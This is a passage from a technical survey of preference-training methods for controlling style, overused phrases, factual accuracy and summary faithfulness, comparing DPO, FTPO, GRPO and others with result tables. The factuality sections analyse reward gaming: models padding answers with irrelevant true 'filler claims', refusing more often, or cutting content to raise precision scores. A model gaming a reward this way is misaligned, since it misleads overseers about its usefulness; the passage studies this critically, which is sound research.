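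Zhou and colleagues credit DPO's KL constraint for preserving coherence. That is doubtful, because DPO doesn't enforce the constraint during training. A simpler explanation is that coherence made up a quarter of the score used to choose the preferred answers, so DPO was training for it directly. SFT imitated the chosen answers, which were the best of several samples from models that hadn't yet learned the task, and a model can't learn from imitation alone what made those answers better than the rest. Both runs also used the same hyperparameters, which may have suited DPO better. A gentler SFT run might have preserved coherence.

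The result also doesn't show whether DPO would make a model warm with less loss of accuracy. Blaming the budget instead of talent changes a factual claim, so the target here is partly content rather than style. None of the four ratings measures whether the new claim is true, so a well-organized text that blames the budget scores highly even if the budget wasn't the reason.

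## Removing overused phrases with DPO and with token-level edits

Overused names and phrases are almost purely a matter of style. Most stories would lose nothing if the heroine had a name other than Elara, so one might expect training to remove these names and phrases with little harm to content. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to remove thousands of them from models' fiction. They compared DPO with their own loss, final token preference optimization (FTPO), which changes the scores of a few tokens at a time and holds the rest in place.

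### Finding the phrases

The model first writes 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit. For each word or phrase $p$, the pipeline computes

$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

which is its frequency in those stories divided by its frequency in human text. The human frequencies of single words come from wordfreq, a library of general word counts. Those of two- and three-word phrases come from Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books, ignoring function words such as "the". In stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text, and "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent.

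Some of these ratios reflect genre as well as overuse. "Stammered" has a ratio of 2,043, but human novelists also use it more than people do in general. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend a baseline of human text with a similar purpose and audience. The baseline for the phrase counts is closer to this than the baseline for the word counts.

The most overused patterns form a banlist. Gemma's has 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. Models overuse many of the same words; "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of 67 models. But the lists differ enough between model families that each model needs its own.

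### Training examples that end in one token

The model then writes more stories with the Antislop sampler, which checks the text for banned patterns during generation. When a whole pattern has appeared, the sampler goes back to its first token, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where the strength $s$ ranges from 0 to 1, and samples again. It waits for the whole pattern because the first token usually has other uses. For example, if a tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" would block many harmless words.

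At low strengths, a banned word still appears when it has no good substitute. Suppose a user wants an essay on tapestry, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next-best token, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s=0.2$, "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099, about 20 times the probability of "Mural". A filter that excludes tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top one then leaves "Tapestry" as the only option.

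Each time the sampler goes back, the pipeline saves a training example containing the text so far, the token that began the pattern (rejected) and the plausible alternatives (chosen). For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". With the Gemma settings, the pipeline drops examples with fewer than four alternatives and keeps fewer examples of the most common patterns.

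The sampler alone removed every banned pattern without lowering writing quality. But backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, which is the main reason to train the model to avoid the patterns instead.

### The FTPO loss

FTPO works on logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. Let $y[c]$ and $y[r]$ be the logits of a chosen and the rejected token, and let $\Delta_c=y[c]-y[r]$ be the chosen token's lead. The preference part of the loss is

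$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}w_c\log\big(1+e^{k-\Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_{c\in C}w_c},\qquad w_c=\mathrm{clamp}\Big(\frac{k-\Delta_c}{k},0,1\Big)$$

$C$ is the set of chosen tokens, and the clamp keeps each weight between 0 and 1. The required lead $k$ is 2 by default, so a chosen token must be about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. If "Freya" trails "Elara" by 1, its weight is 1 and its penalty is 3.05. If it leads by 1, its weight is 0.5 and its penalty is 1.31. Once it leads by 2, its weight is 0 and training stops widening the gap.

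Two more terms compare the logits with those of the reference model:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{target}}=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\big(|y[j]-y_{\text{ref}}[j]|-\tau,\,0\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{nontarget}}=\frac1{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\big(y[j]-y_{\text{ref}}[j]\big)^2$$

The set $T$ contains the chosen and rejected tokens, and $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary. The loss penalizes any movement of tokens in $N$, but penalizes tokens in $T$ only when they move by more than $\tau=0.5$. For Gemma, the total loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+0.05\,\mathcal L_{\text{target}}+0.4\,\mathcal L_{\text{nontarget}}$.

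Penalizing logits instead of probabilities keeps the edit local. If "Elara" falls from 60% to 10%, the probabilities of other tokens must rise by a total of 50 points. A KL penalty would count those increases as drift and counteract them, but the logit penalty is zero for any token whose logit hasn't moved. The last term averages over the whole vocabulary, so it restrains shifts that many tokens share, but it barely penalizes a jump in a single unrelated token's logit.

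### DPO on the same pairs

DPO normally changes the probability of an entire continuation, because it sums log-probabilities over all the tokens. Here, Paech and colleagues ran it on the same one-token examples as FTPO, with one chosen token each. The softmax's normalizing constant then cancels, and DPO's margin becomes

$$m=\big(y[c]-y[r]\big)-\big(y_{\text{ref}}[c]-y_{\text{ref}}[r]\big)$$

DPO's target is even narrower than FTPO's because only two tokens' logits enter the loss. But DPO has no term that holds the other logits in place, so likelihood displacement can still occur, as it did in Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments.

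DPO also keeps widening the gap for much longer. In Li and colleagues' DPO runs, the margin was summed over long answers, so the change per token stayed small, but here the whole margin has to come from a single token. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose gap has grown by 10 still has more than half of its initial weight.

### Results on Gemma-3-12B

Both methods trained LoRA matrices in the last five layers and the output layer. Training stopped once the model preferred the chosen tokens in 85% of examples. GPT-5 scored stories written for 1,000 new prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored long stories of about 30,000 tokens. Lexical diversity is the average of several length-adjusted measures of word variety, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

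| Method and banlist size | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 88.0% | 56.5% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% | 54.1% |
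| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 86.1% | 54.9% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% | 57.1% |

As the list grew, FTPO's lead over DPO in suppressing phrases shrank from 10 points to 2, but its lead in writing quality grew from 6 points to 13. Lexical diversity fell by up to a quarter under DPO. Removing a model's favorite words should make its vocabulary more varied, so the drop suggests that the model began to repeat itself. Paech and colleagues found severe repetition, misspellings and incoherence in the degraded output.

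DPO also scored 1.6 to 2.9 points below FTPO on math and general knowledge at every list size. FTPO itself lost 3.1 points on MMLU with the shortest list. Oddly, both methods lost less on MMLU with longer lists. Paech and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

FTPO worked about as well on Mistral-Small-3.2, where it removed 89.5% of 1,000 patterns and writing quality rose from 72.9 to 74.6. The comparison with DPO used only Gemma.

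### How far DPO's settings explain the damage

DPO was probably not tuned as well as FTPO. The main runs used $\beta=0.1$, a common choice for whole answers. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO with $\beta=1$ lost less than 1% of writing quality and still removed 74.7% of the patterns. FTPO removed 94.4% with a similarly small loss in quality. Most of DPO's damage to the writing is therefore avoidable, but its suppression rate is still about 20 percentage points lower than FTPO's.

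The stopping point also favored FTPO. When Paech and colleagues trained to higher and higher accuracy on the pairs, DPO's writing deteriorated sharply beyond 40%, while FTPO's held up until accuracy neared 100%. The main runs stopped both methods at 85%, well past DPO's 40%. FTPO does have the better trade-off, but DPO need not lose as much writing quality as the table shows. IPO would have been a harder baseline to beat because it also has a target margin.

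### The loss, the tokens and the layers

Both methods trained on the same positions and layers, so those restrictions can't explain why FTPO did better. The cause must be the loss, including its use of several chosen tokens per example, or the settings. Paech and colleagues also changed one part of FTPO at a time, using 10,000 examples and a stopping target of 95%.

| Version of FTPO | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Mean change in rejected logit |
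|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Required lead of 16 instead of 2 | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No penalty on chosen and rejected tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
| Penalty eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

With a required lead of 16, the model ended up repeating single words, a worse result than any DPO run in the main comparison. Training on single tokens in a few layers therefore doesn't prevent this kind of failure by itself. The most important factor seems to be that the loss stops changing the model once the alternatives are ahead.

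In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept DPO's loss but left very frequent tokens, such as "the" and commas, out of its sum. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.7% to 52.8%. This modest gain gives a rough idea of the effect of limiting the tokens alone, although the benchmark measures general preferences rather than phrase removal.

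FTPO removed only 66.4% of 1,000 patterns on Llama-3.3-70B, probably because Paech and colleagues trained only the model's output layer. They did this because preference training tended to cause repetition and other damage in this model. Writing quality fell by just 1.2 points. The output layer converts hidden embeddings into logits but can't change how earlier layers represent the story, so it has less scope to make "Elara" unlikely in one context without affecting others.

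Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, which Paech wrote in July 2026, applies FTPO to reasoning models that repeat the same passage until they run out of space. It trained more layers than earlier work, covering all attention and feed-forward projections as well as the output layer. The share of looping answers fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Even with FTPO's safeguards, longer training tended to damage the models and create new loops, so Liquid AI stopped at an accuracy of just 35%.

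### What the writing scores measure

GPT-5's rubric covers spelling and grammar, formatting faults, coherence, consistency of tense and viewpoint, repetition, and overall quality. It is well suited to detecting the kind of damage DPO caused, but its scores are weak evidence that content survived, because a story with a thinner plot could score just as well if the prose was clean. Paech and colleagues didn't compare the events or ideas in stories from before and after training, and their diversity measure counts words, so it doesn't capture semantic variety.

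Model judges also differ from human readers in what they rate highly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 human stories and 100 stories by five models. Human readers rated the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5, but a model judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity. Lexical diversity, measured by EAD, had no significant correlation with any of the human ratings. FTPO's one-point gain in writing quality with the shortest list therefore means little, but the judge's bias is unlikely to explain DPO's 13-point fall, given the misspellings and repetition.

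*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a test for such judges on scientific ideas. It measures how much a score changes when only the wording changes and, separately, whether the judge detects when the idea gets worse. The same test on stories would show whether GPT-5's rubric can detect lost content.

### Sentence patterns and whole answers

Some overused patterns have no distinctive first token. "It's not X, it's Y" was up to 6.3 times as common in models' stories as in human writing, and it begins with a word that starts many other sentences. The sampler removed it completely from the output of Qwen3-4B by matching the whole pattern.

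*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) tried to remove the pattern from Italian text by training on whole answers. After DPO on 570 pairs, the model ranked the training pairs accurately, but its use of the pattern rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. SFT on the plain answers from 797 pairs reduced the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. The two runs were small and used different data, so they don't establish that SFT is better for this purpose. Boggia also did not measure whether the content stayed the same.

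The SFT model also reduced the pattern too far, to below the human rate of about 12 to 14 uses per 10,000 words in the comparable genres. Boggia argues that training should aim for the human rate. Running the SFT adapter at three quarters of its strength brought the rate in argumentative essays to 12.3 but removed the pattern from speeches entirely.

*Antislop*'s suppression rate does not measure how close a phrase comes to its frequency in human text. A 90% cut would leave "heart hammered ribs" 119 times as common as in human text, but the same cut would push a pattern that started at 6.3 times the human rate below that rate.

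### Removing the reward for a phrase

A developer who controls the whole training process can look for the cause instead. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the personality and entered later SFT data through model-written answers.

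OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Filtering required some judgment because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

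## Training for factual accuracy and the padding it can produce

A reward for factual accuracy can have unintended effects, as OpenAI's personality reward did, because the number of true statements in an answer only roughly measures how much a reader learns. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reran five published methods for making models more accurate and compared them on one base model. None substantially improved on that model, and the rewards favored padding, refusals or very short answers.

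### Five methods and what they reward

Three of the methods train on labels from an automatic fact checker, which splits a long answer into single claims, searches for evidence on each, and labels each one supported or unsupported. If $S$ of $T$ claims are supported, the answer's precision is $S/T$. Coverage is harder to measure because nobody has a list of everything a good answer should contain. The usual substitute is $R_K=\min(1,S/K)$, which gives full credit for $K$ or more supported claims. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and $R_K$.

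*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses SFT followed by DPO. Lin and colleagues had found that training a model on facts it doesn't know makes it invent more, so for factual questions the SFT stage uses the pretrained model's own answers instead of human ones. The DPO stage mixes pairs of answers ranked by precision with pairs ranked by how well they follow instructions. With Llama-2 70B, precision on biographies was 47.9%, compared with 42.3% after ordinary SFT and DPO. FLAME's answers won 51.2% of comparisons against answers from the ordinary model.

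KTO doesn't need preference pairs, so it can also train on single sentences. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels a whole answer desirable if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and a sentence desirable if all its claims are supported. F1@100 for Gemma-2B rose from 61.7% to 86.5%. Most of the gain came from making more claims per answer, which doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

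Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use SFT and then a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO. Its reward is

$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu J$$

where $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the reference model's and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The main model used $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$. Across six benchmarks, it raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 45.0% to 68.1% and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0.

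The other two methods were designed for short questions with a known answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It adds the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports, and a point for correct format. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% on SimpleQA, a set of hard trivia questions.

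*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each training question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and gives it consistently. It adds that estimate to the prompt, then trains the model with SFT on short reference answers, followed by PPO. The reward is one point for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty of up to two points based on the estimate. With a further step that corrects answers using Wikipedia passages, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 74.3% of the questions it was judged to know, compared with 61.5% after plain SFT.

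### All five on one base model

Amatya and colleagues trained each method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. They tested long answers on 495 biography requests and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of 253 fact-seeking instructions. VeriScore, a fact checker, compared each claim with ten web search results, and a language model separately judged whether the claim was relevant to the prompt. The table covers the 490 biography requests that every model answered. Precision is an average over answers, so it differs from the ratio of the first two columns.

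| Model | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Supported and relevant claims | Precision with relevance | F1@20 with relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 10.6 | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 9.7 | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 10.4 | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 10.0 | 23.7% | 0.291 |
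| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 9.0 | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.4 | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision, but it is useless for this task because its typical biography is a few words long. The only other significant improvement is FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20, which stops being significant if $K$ is 23 instead of 20. No method significantly beats the base model on Alpaca-Fact.

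The changes were larger on short questions. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the base model declined to answer 81% and got 3.4% right. FactGRPO declined only 41% and got 5.2% right, so the share answered wrongly rose from about 15% to 53%. FAITH declined none and got 95% wrong. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% for FactGRPO and 17.0% for FAITH, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the base model.

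These were small training runs with one seed each. FactGRPO had 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, so the result is weak evidence of what the full method can do. The measurements also depend on the source used for checking. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produce long answers, and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the base model to significantly above it.

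### How irrelevant facts earn a reward

In one run, Amatya and colleagues left out FactGRPO's relevance term. When they asked the resulting model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it might have no information about him, explained what garden designers do, and named three famous ones. Amatya and colleagues call such true but irrelevant statements filler claims. The response scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward, while a plain "I don't know" would have scored zero because it contains no claims.

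The formula shows when filler pays. If the model adds one claim that has a probability $q$ of being supported, the expected score changes from $S/(T+1)$ to $(S+q)/(T+2)$. This is an increase whenever

$$q>\frac{S}{T+1}$$

so a new claim pays if it is more likely to be supported than the current score. For a famous person, the model can meet that condition with another fact about their life. For an obscure person, facts about their life are risky and general facts about their profession are safe. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest where the model knows least.

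Suppose an answer about an obscure designer makes four claims, three of them supported. Its score is $3/5=0.60$. Adding ten true statements about garden design raises the score to $13/15\approx0.87$ and precision from 75% to 93%, but the reader learns nothing more about the designer. Even if the padded answer loses the relevance bonus of 0.1 and the short answer keeps it, the padded answer still scores higher, at 0.87 compared with 0.70.

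The bonus can still work in practice, because most answers don't offer such an easy gain. Chen and colleagues kept the training algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, $\lambda=0.01$ | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
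| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found its answers full of general statements that were correct but irrelevant. A developer who tracked only precision and the number of supported claims would have picked this model over the one trained with the relevance term.

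The reruns are weaker evidence that the reward causes padding. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that give long answers. Counting only relevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for FactGRPO and 7 for the base model. On Alpaca-Fact, it lowered precision by 15 points for FactGRPO and 13 for the base model. Evidently the base model already pads its answers, and 400 training steps did little to change that. Restoring the relevance term made no measurable difference either. Some of the filler may also have been useful. When two human annotators agreed about a claim labeled "irrelevant," they confirmed the label only 55% of the time.

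A reward could avoid encouraging padding by specifying in advance which facts matter. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that combines a factual checklist, prepared for each question before training, with a general preference reward and a length penalty. If the checklist contained only facts about Diego Suarez, true statements about garden design would earn no credit from it, but someone has to compile those facts first.

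### How precision rises while useful information falls

A model can also raise precision by leaving claims out. If an answer with 20 claims, 12 of them supported, is cut to six claims, five of them supported, precision rises from 60% to 83%, and the first term of FactGRPO's reward rises from $12/21\approx0.57$ to $5/7\approx0.71$. The shorter answer has seven fewer errors but also seven fewer correct facts, and F1@20 falls from 0.60 to 0.38. Whether the shorter answer is better depends on its use. In a list of a drug's side effects, for example, a missing item can do as much harm as a wrong one.

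Lin and colleagues saw this trade-off when they ran DPO on different pairs from the same SFT model. The table gives results on their version of Alpaca-Fact, except for the win rates, which cover the full AlpacaEval set.

| Pairs used for DPO | Precision | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Win rate over instruction pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 41.6% | 22.9 | 34.6 | 50.0% |
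| Factual precision | 48.2% | 17.5 | 19.0 | 40.8% |
| Both | 45.0% | 23.1 | 28.7 | 51.7% |

Training on factual pairs alone removed nearly half of the errors, but also almost a quarter of the correct facts. Training on both kinds of pairs removed about a sixth of the errors and kept the correct facts. All three runs used the same objective, so the difference in how many correct facts the model kept came from the mix of data.

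KnowRL's improvement comes almost entirely from refusing more often. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and the model answered five of 300 questions correctly both before and after training. Replacing wrong answers with refusals is still worthwhile. This outcome is expected because the reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average, so refusing is better whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

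Amatya and colleagues gave 500 SimpleQA questions to the model that Ren and colleagues released. They found that it refused 93% of the questions and got two right, while its starting model refused 10% and got nine right. Yet accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% on the measure used for KnowRL, because that measure excludes refused questions.

FAITH shortens answers so much that they lose information. In Amatya and colleagues' rerun, the average biography shrank from 274 words to three. SFT on short reference answers is a stronger cause than the reward, because it had already cut biographies to three words before PPO began. The reward doesn't penalize short answers, but it doesn't favor them over long ones. It counts an answer as correct if either the answer or the reference contains the other, so a single matching word can earn the same full credit as a paragraph containing the right answer.

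The part of FAITH's reward that depends on the model's estimated knowledge probably has little effect. As Dong and colleagues define it, this part depends only on the question, so it is the same for every answer to that question and cancels out of the RLHF optimum. This fits the rerun, in which the model almost never refused, even on questions it was judged not to know.

### What the reruns failed to reproduce

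Amatya and colleagues also tried to repeat each method in its original setup, and none of the published results held up in full.

FLAME's gain in accuracy replicated at 70 billion parameters but was smaller, at 2.6 points instead of 5.6. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not replicate, with a win rate of 37.7% instead of 51.2%. Part of the gap may be due to the use of a substitute judge and reward models, because the original judge was no longer available and Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models.

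The released FactAlign version of Llama-3-8B improved by 2.7 points of F1@100, compared with the 7.3 that Huang and Chen had reported. The total number of claims barely changed, so this gain, at least, did not come from writing more. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. A model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves got worse, but they had left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had also found no gain without it.

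FactGRPO's shortened run raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with original gains of about 20 points. The number of supported claims fell instead of rising. FAITH's PPO stage added 0.3 points of precision, compared with 1.2 in the original.

### Effects of the objective and effects of the reward

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the reward matters more than the choice between fresh samples and stored answers. Their shared benchmark can't establish this, because the five methods differ in data and objective as well as reward. It does show that SFT caused the largest losses. Before any reinforcement learning, TruthfulQA accuracy had fallen to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH. The stage after SFT changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points for any method, although longer training might have changed it more.

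The original experiments allow cleaner comparisons. When Ren and colleagues changed KnowRL's refusal reward from +1 to −1, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 57.7% to 78.7%, about what it had been before training. When they kept the reward and replaced GRPO with three other reinforcement learning algorithms, the share stayed between 59% and 61%.

Chen and colleagues' results also allow an estimate of how much the objective contributes. DPO on pairs chosen for precision gave a win rate of 37.8%. GRPO with a reward for precision alone gave 43.5%, and adding the relevance term raised that to 54.4%. Of the 17-point gap between DPO and the final model, about 6 points came from changing the objective and sampling fresh answers, and about 11 came from the relevance term. The split is rough because the DPO pairs were also restricted to answers of similar length. Precision was 68–70%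 in all three models, so most of the gain from the reward was in relevance.

### Summaries trained on two imperfect metrics

Summarization is a useful second test because a checker needs only the source text to verify a summary. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models to prefer beam-search summaries over randomly sampled ones. Beam search looks for the most probable whole summary, and they assumed that its summary was always more faithful than the sampled one.

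Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, replaced that assumption with two automatic metrics. One compares the meaning of the summary with that of the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. They kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, which removed 27–37% of pairs. The two summaries in a pair had very similar wording but may differ in their facts, which makes these pairs close to the reverse of style-only pairs.

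The results below are for XSUM, a set of news articles. AlignScore measures consistency with the source, and ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a human-written summary. GPT-4o-mini judged overall quality on 500 articles.

| Model | AlignScore before and after | ROUGE-L before and after | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 61.9 → 86.6 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 59.7 → 75.8 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
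| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.1 → 88.7 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 82.5 → 83.2 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |

Consistency improved in every model, but only BART remained competitive in overall quality. This may be because the judge, according to its stated reasons, preferred summaries with more detail, and the trained models had dropped details that risked being wrong. Ye and colleagues consider many of those details unnecessary, and the human summaries used to compute ROUGE-L sometimes contain invented facts. Still, Lin and colleagues found the same tradeoff between precision and coverage with DPO on factual pairs. AlignScore may also overstate the improvement in consistency because, like one of the training metrics, it tests whether the source implies the summary.

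Training on a single metric sometimes made a model less consistent, but training on both improved every model. For Llama on nearly identical pairs, training on the meaning metric alone lowered AlignScore from 86.1 to 85.0. Training on both metrics raised it to 87.5, and dropping pairs where the metrics disagreed raised it to 88.7.

The labels had a much larger effect on BART. Ye and colleagues paired its beam-search summaries with ones made by always taking the most probable next word. When they labeled the beam-search summary as better in every pair, following Choi and colleagues' rule, AlignScore fell from 61.9 to 36.3. When they used the two metrics to label the pairs instead, it rose to 86.1. Both runs used DPO on the same kind of pairs, so the roughly 50-point difference came from which summaries counted as better and which pairs the filter removed.

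## Six objectives trained on the same preference data

Karouzos and colleagues kept the preference data the same and changed the objective, whereas Ye and colleagues had kept DPO and changed which summary in each pair counted as better. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on one kind of text and tested them on another. They concluded that the objective matters less than the adaptation strategy, the choice of data used to prepare a model for the new kind of text. Their scores support this mainly because of one strategy, pseudo-labeling, in which a stronger model writes the preferred answers.

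### Three tests and four strategies

Each test has a source domain, which supplies human preferences, and a target domain, which doesn't.

- Summaries: the source is informal posts from Reddit, with about 92,000 preference pairs. The target is news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, whose human-written highlights are formal and packed with the main facts.
- Questions: the source is a Reddit forum for engineers, and the target is one for cooks.
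- Safety: the source is harmful requests about cybercrime, and the target is requests about violence and physical harm. A moderation model from OpenAI scores the answers.

The simplest strategy, source only, uses source data for both SFT and the preference training that follows. Mixed SFT adds target texts to the SFT stage, while target SFT uses only target texts in that stage. Both then train on the source preferences. Pseudo-labeling uses AI-written target data in both stages.

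The table gives Llama's win rates against human-written summaries, first on Reddit posts and then on news. The SFT row is for the model trained without a preference stage. Before any of this training, Llama scored 45.0% on Reddit posts and 16.0% on news.

| Objective | Source only | Mixed SFT | Target SFT | Pseudo-labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6%, 36.1% | 61.6%, 57.3% | 66.2%, 54.9% | 95.7%, 83.4% |
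| DPO | 89.9%, 58.1% | 87.7%, 68.5% | 67.8%, 56.8% | 95.8%, 78.5% |
| KTO | 81.1%, 51.1% | 60.9%, 55.4% | 65.1%, 56.4% | 95.4%, 83.0% |
| ORPO | 61.0%, 35.3% | 60.8%, 57.0% | 65.0%, 57.1% | 96.8%, 82.4% |
| PPO | 44.3%, 59.7% | 62.5%, 58.1% | 45.1%, 60.1% | 71.9%, 61.4% |
| GRPO | 62.6%, 58.8% | 67.9%, 60.7% | 60.1%, 63.1% | 87.2%, 80.2% |

With source data only, DPO's score fell by 32 points from Reddit to news, while GRPO's fell by 4 and PPO's rose by 15. DPO's drop is large because its Reddit score was so high, and its news score is within two points of GRPO's and PPO's. PPO's rise is largely due to its low Reddit score, which was 15 points below that of the SFT model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues take these changes as a sign that objectives trained on stored answers transfer poorly, which seems to underrate DPO. KTO did somewhat worse than DPO on news, and ORPO did no better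 than SFT.

The SFT stage also affects how much an objective changes a model's scores. After target SFT, DPO on the Reddit pairs barely changed Llama's scores. When Karouzos and colleagues added a round of SFT on Reddit summaries before DPO, the scores rose to 91.9% on Reddit and 65.6% on news. With OLMo, DPO left both scores at about 41% after source-only SFT, but raised them to 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news after mixed SFT. Each score comes from the final checkpoint of a run with a fixed seed, so some of these jumps may be due to chance.

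### Does the strategy matter more than the objective?

One test of the claim is to average the published target scores over the six objectives, which gives a score for each strategy, and over the strategies, which gives a score for each objective. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst average of each kind.

| Target test | Gap between strategies | Gap between objectives | Strategies, without pseudo-labeling | Objectives, without pseudo-labeling |
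|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Llama | 28.3 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| News, OLMo | 25.9 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 17.1 |
| Cooking, Llama | 13.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Cooking, OLMo | 8.8 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 11.8 |

With all four strategies included, the choice of strategy matters more than the choice of objective in three of the four rows. Without pseudo-labeling, the objective matters more in every row. The second comparison slightly favors the objective, because the range of six objective averages tends to be wider than the range of three strategy averages. But some individual differences are large. On news, OLMo scored 40.4% after mixed SFT alone and 66.9% when DPO followed.

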